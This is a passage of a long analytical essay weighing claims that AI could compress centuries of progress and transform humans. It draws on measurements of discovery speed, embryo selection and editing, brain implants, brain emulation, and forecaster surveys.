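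They add that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could occur even if medicine made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced far enough. That is true if progress means knowledge, but Jones and Tonetti's weak links are the more relevant model if it means better lives, because advances in mathematics can't make up for a missing medicine.

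Simulation and better theory are the most promising of these because they replace physical steps with thinking. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by the measurements it is based on. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining, and no comparable collection exists for most of biology. Better experimental design can also reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but each experiment still takes as long.

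Robots increase the amount of physical work that can be done, but they can multiply only so fast. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, automated factories could double their number every two years if they all made more factories, but only three-quarters of them do. Total capacity then doubles about every two and a half years. That is growth of about 32% a year, roughly ten times as fast as the world economy grows now. At their most optimistic, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider doubling times of days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week. The comparison shows that physics allows complicated machines to copy themselves that fast, but not how to build them.

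### Where discovery has sped up

The leftover share should be smallest in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and a computer can check many of the results. It should be larger in software and largest in laboratory science. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026, searched public records for a change in the pace of discovery around January 2026. The figures for software flaws below are full-year estimates scaled up from the first six to eight months of the year.

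| Measure | Pace in 2025 | Pace in 2026 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in OpenSSL | 6 a year | About 66 a year | 11 |
| Security flaws in cURL | 9 a year | About 75 a year | 8 |
| Security flaws in Firefox | 210 a year | About 580 a year | 2.8 |
| Security flaws in Microsoft products | 1,243 a year | About 3,150 a year | 2.5 |
| New preprints in combinatorics | 368 a month | 743 in July | 2 |

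The discovery of software flaws has sped up the most. In OpenSSL and cURL, two widely used networking tools, AI accounts for most of the increase. Many of the new flaws are minor, though. In the first half of 2026, the number of known flaws rose by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to exploit rose by only 10%. People may also be spending far more money on the search, so the increase may not come from speed alone.

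METR found a likely but less certain acceleration in mathematics. Twice as many papers does not mean twice as many results, so METR also examined lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. Researchers solved 13 of Ben Green's 100 problems between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. By August 2026 they had solved two more problems and half of another, and AI had contributed to one of the two full solutions and to the partial one. An AI model also helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale had put on a list of problems for the twenty-first century. But AI had solved none of the 78 problems on a list in computational geometry.

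Those counts were made before the autumn, when AI settled famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to a Quanta Magazine report linked in von Hippel's *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these problems. By the end of November, there was also an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the same list. Von Hippel, a former physicist, had challenged AI companies to complete a calculation in theoretical physics that seemed out of reach because it required so much computation. Anthropic's Claude completed it within about a month.

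These results show that AI can now do some of the hardest work in fields that need only thought and computation. But they are hard to convert into years of progress. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, but nobody knows how much longer people would have taken to prove it. Mathematicians also still have to understand what AI has proved before they can build on it themselves. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would settle nearly all current questions by the end of the year, and that people would understand few of the answers.

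Code optimisation has the most surprising record. The work needs no laboratory, and a computer can measure the result at once, yet METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, and only one change, which made it 0.6% faster, is credited to a language model. AI has set a record for training a small image classifier, but the gain was not outstanding by historical standards. METR calls the lack of clear acceleration a puzzle. AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, which would also fit the faster progress that METR later measured inside Anthropic. Or people may have already found most of the large gains in these programs. In either case, quick feedback alone isn't enough to make a field accelerate.

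### In the laboratory and across science

Scientists report a modest gain from AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. If they work 40 hours a week, the saving is a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half of the respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI was much less helpful with laboratory experiments. Codreanu told Gamble that tasks AI may not yet do well still limit discovery.

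In *Science at the Frontier* (November 2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists had sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. After about a third of requests, the scientists came back to check, clarify or revise the answer. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for a research plan from OpenAI are probably more optimistic than most.

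Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), reports that researchers used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the two tasks researchers in an accompanying survey considered most important. Hardly any sessions involved physical tasks.

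The study also estimates that AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that automating every non-physical step could raise it by a factor of 15 or 16. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work keeps the gains in biology and chemistry lower. These are scenarios from an economic model, not forecasts or measurements. By the slowest-step formula, a maximum of 16 would mean that about 6% of the work cannot be shortened, so even the most favourable fields would fall far short of a factor of 2,000.

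Published research showed little acceleration up to the end of 2025. Brand (2026) examined about 70,000 preprints and the records of many more in *Where is the acceleration of science?* The number of papers on AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, but most other fields had sped up only slightly, if at all. Papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before. Established researchers were named on more papers, but mainly because teams had grown. Brand also had AI models check 4,800 proofs, expecting to find fewer mistakes because authors could now run the same checks before publishing. The error rate had, if anything, gone up in 2025. The jump in combinatorics came after 2025, so the overall trend in mathematics may already have changed.

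Expert judgement may be another slow step. In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes building tools for exact calculations with Claude, which found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. Schwartz then worked with experts in those fields to find questions that mattered to them, and faster calculations do not give experts more time for this work.

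### How fast institutions adopt what science finds

A discovery changes little until people use it. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity or the internet, but to spread at a similar pace. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption also trails invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous.

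Kapoor and Narayanan have since taken faster AI progress into account. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than AI's abilities will. But they treat a bottleneck as something to study and remove. If drug testing is the slow step, for example, the next question is whether computer models or better regulation could shorten it.

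Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected all the papers that AI agents had written. The researchers say forecasts of a compressed century often ignore organisations and regulation, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example. That is unfair to Amodei, who lists both among the limits, though he expects AI to find ways around them sooner than Kapoor and colleagues do.

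MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree about institutions. They write that if technology moved ten times faster while people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology moved 2,000 times faster, they would be awake for 30 seconds a day. They also mention that the US drug regulator did not meet to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine until almost a month after its trial results, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

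Their best answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is competition between countries. If a few countries removed their barriers, they would grow so much faster that others would feel pressure to follow. Even one country that waived its permits and built as fast as it could might soon have most of the world's industry. This is a serious objection to the view that cautious institutions will set the pace everywhere. It is also consistent with history, since China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after the reforms of 1978, and many governments have since tried to copy parts of its approach.

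But competition removes only the delays that people have chosen. Factories typically take one to three years to build, and the extreme case MacAskill and Moorhouse give is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took ten months. At a 2,000-fold speed-up, a factory that normally takes two years would have to be finished in under nine hours.

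## Whether new technology could change human beings that quickly

The fourth premise is that new technology changes people themselves. Several of the proposed routes would be slow because they start with an embryo, and a newborn takes about 20 years to grow up. Others, such as brain implants, could in principle work on people who are already adults.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and calculate polygenic scores, the same kind of weighted sums that geneticists have calculated for ancient Europeans. The parents can then choose the embryo with the best score. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, IVF patients in some countries can already do this.

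In 2014, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise intelligence. They assumed that genetic differences between sibling embryos give their future IQs a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and that a clinic could read those differences perfectly. The best of ten embryos would then be on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points. The table shows their figures beside the same calculation for less accurate genetic predictions.

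| Embryos | Perfect knowledge (Shulman and Bostrom) | Score explaining 33% of differences in IQ | Score explaining 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 15.3 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 10.9 |

Later estimates are lower, mainly because real scores are far from perfect. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit at 9 points for the best of ten, because the variants that researchers can readily measure explain only about a third of the differences in test results. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated a gain of about 2.5 points with the scores then available. They also examined families with many adult children and found that, in most of them, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

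Scores have improved since then. A reader commenting in the magazine Aporia wrote that the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, gives a gain of about 7 IQ points for choosing the best of ten embryos. That would require a score that explains about 18% of the differences in IQ. The figure comes from the seller and assumes the chosen embryo leads to a birth. *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025) is much more pessimistic, citing calculations that a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos to shift a trait by one standard deviation, which is 15 points for IQ. With perfect knowledge, about 30 embryos would be enough, so the disagreement is largely about how accurate the scores can become.

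The first child whose parents used polygenic scores to choose an embryo was born in 2020, so nobody can yet check these forecasts against adults. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes the method as experimental and says that most of the data come from models. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, from 2026, reports that professional societies consider the method not ready for clinical use. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* notes that the scores work less well in some populations and environments than in others.

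About one in forty American babies begins with IVF. Even if every one of them were the best of ten embryos and gained 7 IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by less than a fifth of a point. Advocates can reply that a small number of people do most of the research. Among the selected children, IQs above 145 would be about four times as common as usual. Shulman and Bostrom, in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), call human capital a major input to scientific progress, but they expect selection alone to have a significant, probably not drastic, effect over 50 years.

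### Many generations in a laboratory

Selection would achieve far more if each round could start from the winners of the last. Normally, that means waiting 20 or 30 years for the chosen children to have children of their own. *Iterated embryo selection* traces a possible shortcut to a 2009 proposal by Shulman:

1. Choose the best of a set of embryos.
2. Take stem cells from the chosen embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
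3. Combine these to make new embryos.
4. Repeat, and transfer an embryo to a mother only after the last round.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos in each round would add less than 65 IQ points over five rounds and less than 130 over ten. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years, and the resulting child would be an adult about 21 years later.

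The second step is the main obstacle. Researchers have bred mice from laboratory-grown eggs since 2012, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs with the nuclei of skin cells. Fewer than one in ten developed for six days after fertilisation, and those embryos had abnormal chromosomes. The method also needs a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it would not supply the large number of eggs that repeated selection requires.

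Even with a reliable supply of sex cells, errors could build up over ten rounds of laboratory culture. The scores would also have to stay accurate far outside the range in which researchers measured them. A variant that adds a fraction of a point in ordinary people might add nothing, or do harm, in someone who carries thousands of others like it, and researchers could find out only by raising the children.

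### Editing many genes at once

Parents can only select from the variants they carry, whereas gene editing could introduce others. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing up to ten variants for each of several diseases. They assumed that the variants that studies had linked to a disease also caused it, then calculated the lifetime risk for a person with the protective version at every edited site.

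The predicted effects are large. The risk of type 2 diabetes falls from 10% to 0.2% and that of Alzheimer's disease from 5% to under 0.6%, though depression falls only from 15% to 9%. Five edits would lower LDL cholesterol by about five standard deviations, beyond anything seen in people today. These figures apply only to people with edited genomes. A 50-fold reduction in diabetes across the population, as The New World described the result, would require editing nearly everyone. If 1% of people had the cholesterol edits, the population's average LDL cholesterol would fall by only 0.05 standard deviations.

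Cholesterol is an unusually easy target because a few rare variants have large protective effects. Visscher and colleagues think gene editing might one day change intelligence greatly, but they did not calculate by how much. They note that a typical variant shifts a trait by less than about 1% of a standard deviation. At 1% per edit, a gain of 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) would take about 100 successful edits. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants might become technically possible in about 30 years, but that it is highly uncertain whether doing so would be practical or desirable.

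The model's central assumption is also doubtful, since researchers have identified few of the variants that cause common diseases. Many of the variants linked to disease are merely close to the causal one on the chromosome. Visscher and colleagues show that if the two most important of the ten heart disease variants had no effect, the reduction in risk would shrink from 32-fold to less than 10-fold. A variant that protects against one disease may also raise the risk of another. Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell argue in a reply in the same journal, *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), that the risks are considerable and the benefits uncertain.

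Experiments in 2026 reduced one of those risks. Dieter Egli and colleagues used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on human embryos and found fewer of the chromosomal abnormalities that earlier methods had caused. In The Hastings Center's *Off Target*, Emily Dawson and Lainie Ross point out that unintended edits remained and that some cells lacked the intended one. The team had not used the most sensitive test for unintended edits, so it may have missed some. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Taking a closer look at recent reporting on gene-edited embryos* quotes Nucleus Genomics, the company supporting the next phase, on its plans for a "Genetic Optimization" business.

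Fewer edits might be enough if each had a large effect. Doctors can treat sickle cell disease by editing a genetic switch that controls the production of fetal haemoglobin, and the edit has a far larger effect than the natural variant that led researchers to the switch. AI could help find similar switches for other traits, if they exist. But brain development involves thousands of genes, and a large change to one that affects many others is also more likely to do damage.

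### Implants and the speed of thought

Brain–computer interfaces record the activity of neurons, and software turns this activity into text or cursor movements. Some of the best results come from Casey Harrell, a man with the paralysing disease ALS who has 256 electrodes in a part of his brain that coordinates speech. According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), Harrell used the implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, communicating at an average of 56 words a minute. In controlled tests, the system got more than 99% of words right.

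Other implants decode attempted finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute. Elon Musk's Neuralink has reached 40 and aims for 140, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

The trials remain small. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. UCLH's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven of them had their operations in London in late 2025. In November 2026, Neuralink said US regulators had let it begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device.

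Healthy people communicate faster than this, but they are still surprisingly slow. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* how much information people take in or express, counting only differences that matter for the task. An advanced typist produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's output is about 10 bits per second. The senses take in far more, about a billion bits per second.

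The table applies the same conversion to the implants.

| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Brown University's typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's typing speed | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target | 140 | 12 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 | 13 |

Fingers and mouths do not seem to limit the rate. Zheng and Meister consider a champion who memorised a Rubik's cube in about five and a half seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or about 65 bits, so the champion took in about 12 bits per second without having to express anything. Zheng and Meister therefore predict that Musk, who wants Neuralink to give people a high-bandwidth connection to AI, would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well.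 They call the belief that the mind holds far more than it can express "the Musk illusion".

The figure of 10 bits per second is rough. Zheng and Meister's examples range from about 5 for memorising ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Angle, writing for the implant maker Paradromics, puts the limit below 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but thought that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

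Implants can carry more information than this. Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second in a benchmark test of its implant. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why a higher rate might not let anyone communicate faster. An implant might detect a word that someone is reading silently, considering or deliberately holding back, but the word becomes communication only when the person chooses it, and there is a limit to how fast people can choose. Better prediction can reduce the number of choices and more electrodes can reduce errors, so Jiang expects real gains that diminish as implants improve. But all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of thought that an implant could reach.

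### Kurzweil's merged minds

Kurzweil expects a far larger change. The New Republic's *The Prophet* quotes his book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024): "We will extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* reports that he now places the singularity in the 2040s rather than in 2045, and that he defines it as people merging with superintelligent technology.

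The date originally came from a calculation about hardware. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the steps. He assumed that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second and that $1,000 would buy the same capacity by the mid-2040s. He also assumed that the world would spend at least $10^12 a year on computing, which would buy a billion times that capacity. The calculation did not consider how people would connect to the machines.

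If people used all this computing power through a channel of 10 bits per second, they would be directing a very powerful assistant, but their own thinking would not have grown a millionfold. Kurzweil's answer is that the machines would become part of the brain and so change human thinking itself. He imagines layers of virtual neurons in the cloud that connect directly to the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and extend it. Zheng and Meister's measurements do not rule this out. By their estimate, a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as a whole person's behaviour, so a connection to millions of neurons could in principle carry vastly more.

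The engineering is a long way off, however. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the data rate of the best neural recordings, most of them in animals, has increased about 100-fold since 2008. At that pace, an implant with 256 electrodes in 2026 would have about 44,000 in 2045. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons. A forecast of merged minds by 2045 therefore depends on a different technology, such as the tiny robots in the bloodstream that Kurzweil has long predicted.

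A brain would also have to learn to use the extra neurons. Jiang points out that the brain's rhythms have stayed much the same across mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size, perhaps because the timing has to match that of muscles. The brain did not evolve to coordinate thought that runs orders of magnitude faster. Engineers also cannot simply copy a pianist's skill into someone else's cortex, because the pattern would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang thinks stimulation may speed up practice but not replace it. He leaves open whether an interface could write in purely factual knowledge.

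### Copying a brain

Another route would replace the brain with a whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the processes inside that particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but it would probably give a made-up answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

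Researchers would need to map the brain's wiring, record its activity and use both to build a working model. They have come closest in small animals.

| Animal | Wiring | Most extensive recordings of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | Complete maps of about ten individuals | About half of all neurons |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of male and female brains | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | Complete scans, with tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
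| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, or 1% |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in hospital patients |

Models of the worm reproduce some of its basic behaviours, and models of the whole fly brain predict how its circuits respond during feeding and grooming. Computers have also run simulations close to the size of a human brain, but with simplified neurons and without a real person's wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues do not count any of this as a finished emulation. It is still unclear which details matter, and most models leave out the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

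The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are larger and harder to trace, so the real figure would be higher. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

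An optimist can reply that much of the work on brain emulation suits AI. Programs that trace neurons have already saved a lot of human labour, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a large AI workforce could speed it up enormously. Researchers can also scan dead tissue for as long as they like. But severe physical limits apply to recording a living human brain neuron by neuron, so researchers would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from the wiring. Nobody yet knows how to do that reliably, or how to confirm that the result is faithful.

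If emulation worked, it could produce an enormous leap in capability quickly, because an emulation could run faster than a brain and make copies of itself. Whether that would be a leap in human capability depends on whether an emulation is still the person who was scanned. The scan destroys the brain, so anyone who expects to survive it must believe that it is. If they are right, people with extraordinary abilities could exist soon after the first successful emulation, but if they are wrong, the person has died and left behind a very capable machine. Either way, people who kept their biological brains could do no more unaided than before.

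### Delays that intelligence alone does not remove

Growing up is the clearest example of a step that faster thinking does not shorten. To match a 2,000-fold speed-up, childhood would have to last less than four days. A person who develops from an embryo edited in 2030 will not be an adult until about 2048, so embryo editing cannot change the adult population within a decade.

The optimists' best reply is that adults' genes could be edited too. Doctors already edit the blood cells of patients with sickle cell disease, and Visscher and colleagues think such treatments may become safe and cheap enough to make embryo editing unnecessary for some conditions. But the brain is one of the hardest tissues to reach. Many genes that affect intelligence probably act by guiding the brain's development, so editing them in an adult might be too late.

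Trials take time as well. In May 2023, Neuralink received permission to test its implant in people. According to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), the company's new trial will follow each participant for 24 months, so even the first cannot finish before late 2028. The participants have severe paralysis and much to gain, so regulators would presumably want stronger evidence of safety before letting surgeons operate on healthy people. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, and that regulators approve very effective ones much faster, as they did with the COVID-19 vaccines. A large benefit does show up sooner and in fewer people, but detecting a harm that takes ten years to appear would still take at least ten years.

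The full effects of changes made before birth could take a lifetime to appear. An edit meant to prevent Alzheimer's disease has its main effect after age 65, and some of its harms could appear just as late or in the next generation. Implants can also outlast the companies that support them. Zheng and Meister describe patients left with unsupported retinal implants after the manufacturers went out of business.

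Visscher and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by copying only combinations of protective variants that occur naturally. About one person in two billion should carry all ten of the protective variants they considered for Alzheimer's disease, so a few such people may be alive today. If researchers can find them, they could provide decades of evidence at once. This approach would not help with an evolutionary-scale leap, because by definition nobody alive has made one.

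Law and consent may be the most flexible of these limits. After He Jiankui announced the birth of two gene-edited babies in 2018, China imprisoned him, and many scientists called for a moratorium on heritable edits. Adults can choose for themselves whether to get an implant. Parents routinely make decisions for their children, but a heritable edit also affects later descendants, who have no say in it.

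Public attitudes to screening and editing embryos vary and can change. In surveys, only 13% to 28% of people approved of screening embryos for intelligence, but approval of IVF was also low before the first birth in 1978 and rose sharply afterwards. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country. Visscher and colleagues warn that countries might allow such editing for fear of falling behind others, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to weaken barriers to industrial growth. A government could change its law within months, but the first results would take another 20 years to appear.

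### When the assistant does the work

Tools avoid most of these delays. Within an hour of starting to use an AI assistant, an adult can produce a working program in a language they have never learned. They can do more with the tool than they could before, but it is less clear whether they have become more capable themselves when the assistant has done nearly all the work.

Harrell's implant shows how a tool can do a great deal without replacing the person. Software predicts the words from noisy signals, but Harrell decides what to say and can tell whether the result is right. He rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct. Someone who asks an assistant for a program they cannot read has much less control. They supply the goal and can check whether the program seems to work, but they may not notice a serious flaw. They can benefit from the program without learning to write one,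 much as someone who hires an architect can get a house built without learning to design it.

The evidence is mixed on how well people perform without an AI assistant after using one. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey and gave some of them a chatbot while they practised mathematics. Those students' practice scores rose by 48%, but in an exam without the chatbot they did 17% worse than students who had never had it. A second version, which replaced answers with hints that teachers had helped design, largely avoided this harm. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that people lost most when they used an assistant mainly for answers.

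Experienced professionals may lose skills too. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

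Go players have improved with help from machines that can beat them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AI programs surpassed the best players in 2016. The players also tried more moves that nobody had played before. Players get no help during a game, so their own skill has improved. The improvement took years of study, and the programs are still far stronger.

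Such learning also has a limit. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A good AI tutor could make far better use of a student's time by choosing what to teach and correcting mistakes immediately. But if AI made discoveries thousands of times faster than people do now, no one could learn more than a tiny part of them, and people would have to rely on their AI assistants for the rest.

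## What forecasters expect and why many discount the claim

The main surveys of forecasters cover only accelerations, such as a tripling in the pace of AI progress, that are much smaller than 20,000 years of progress in a decade. Doubts about those smaller accelerations are therefore only indirect evidence about the claim. Someone who sees an 8% chance of a tripling before 2029 must think a 2,000-fold speed-up by then is even less likely, but could still expect one in the 2040s.

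### Odds on smaller accelerations

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups about a tripling in the speed of AI progress. One group was eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting. The other was ten superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* measures progress in effective compute. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If progress tripled in speed and stayed there, a decade would bring 30 years of AI progress at the earlier pace.

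The gap between experts and superforecasters nearly closed when participants supposed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The experts then gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Supposing that AI had scored highly on day-long research tasks changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027. The group was so small that one or two people changing their minds could move the medians, and METR found signs that some participants had understood the question differently.

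The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry among its 339 experts, and reports that the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. In the spring 2026 round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of past technologies. They used a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Vinge also compared the singularity to the rise of humans, and none of the other forecasts comes as close to an evolutionary-scale leap. However, this forecast is about AI's impact on society rather than what people themselves will be able to do.

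| Forecast | Asked in | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress triples in speed before 2029 | 2025 | 20% | 8% |
| AI's impact by 2040 matches electricity | 2026 | 35% | 34% |
| AI's impact by 2040 matches agriculture | 2026 | 24% | 23% |
| AI's impact by 2040 matches the rise of humans | 2026 | 11% | 8.5% |
| World output grows by over 15% in some year by 2100 | 2022 | 19% | 2.75% |

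The growth forecasts come from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. If normal growth is 3%, a year of 15% growth produces about five years of normal progress. Superforecasters considered such a year very unlikely, and even that much progress would be about 400 times too small for the claim.

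These answers depended heavily on wording. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports a follow-up survey in which the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070 and a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100. Among AI specialists, the figures were 15% and 5%. But the survey defined transformative AI as growth above 15%, so the chance by 2100 should have been at least as high as the chance by 2070. Such forecasts are useful as rough estimates, but small differences between them mean little.

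In autumn 2023, a survey of more than 2,700 people who had published at leading AI conferences included a question closer to the claim. The survey team asked some of them how likely it was that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. Under that argument, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Just over half of those who answered put the chance at about even or higher. They were judging an argument that assumes this automation, not predicting whether or when it would happen. Knowing how to build AI also does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

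Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depend on conditions that are easy to overlook. The institute defines AGI as a system on the market that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation better than nine in ten professionals, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the median date if that happened was 2050. The forecasts therefore imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 20% chance by 2039.

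The institute also asked the panel what share of its members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" AI progress as the best description of the world. In this scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The panel's answer was 23%, which is a forecast of other people's opinions. It is widely misread as the odds of rapid progress by 2030, as in Aigazine's report. The institute corrected its own report after critics pointed this out.

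About 73% of the experts on the panel expected AI to make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, compared with 49% of the public. About 68% of the experts, however, thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships. None of these forecasters predicted a leap on the scale of evolution.

### Dates that have passed

One reason to discount the claim is that earlier versions came with dates, and some of those dates have passed. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has about four years left.

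Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which gives some support to Quiggin's joke that AI is always 20 years away. Experts' and non-experts' predictions looked much like each other and like predictions that had already failed, so the forecasts seemed little better than guesses.

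This is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but not to conclude that the event will never happen. People will make many premature forecasts of anything that takes a long time to arrive. Those who expect AI soon also have more reason to publish a date than those who expect it in 200 years, so collections of public predictions probably lean towards early dates. And Simon had no equivalent of today's benchmarks, which can show within months whether a forecast is going wrong.

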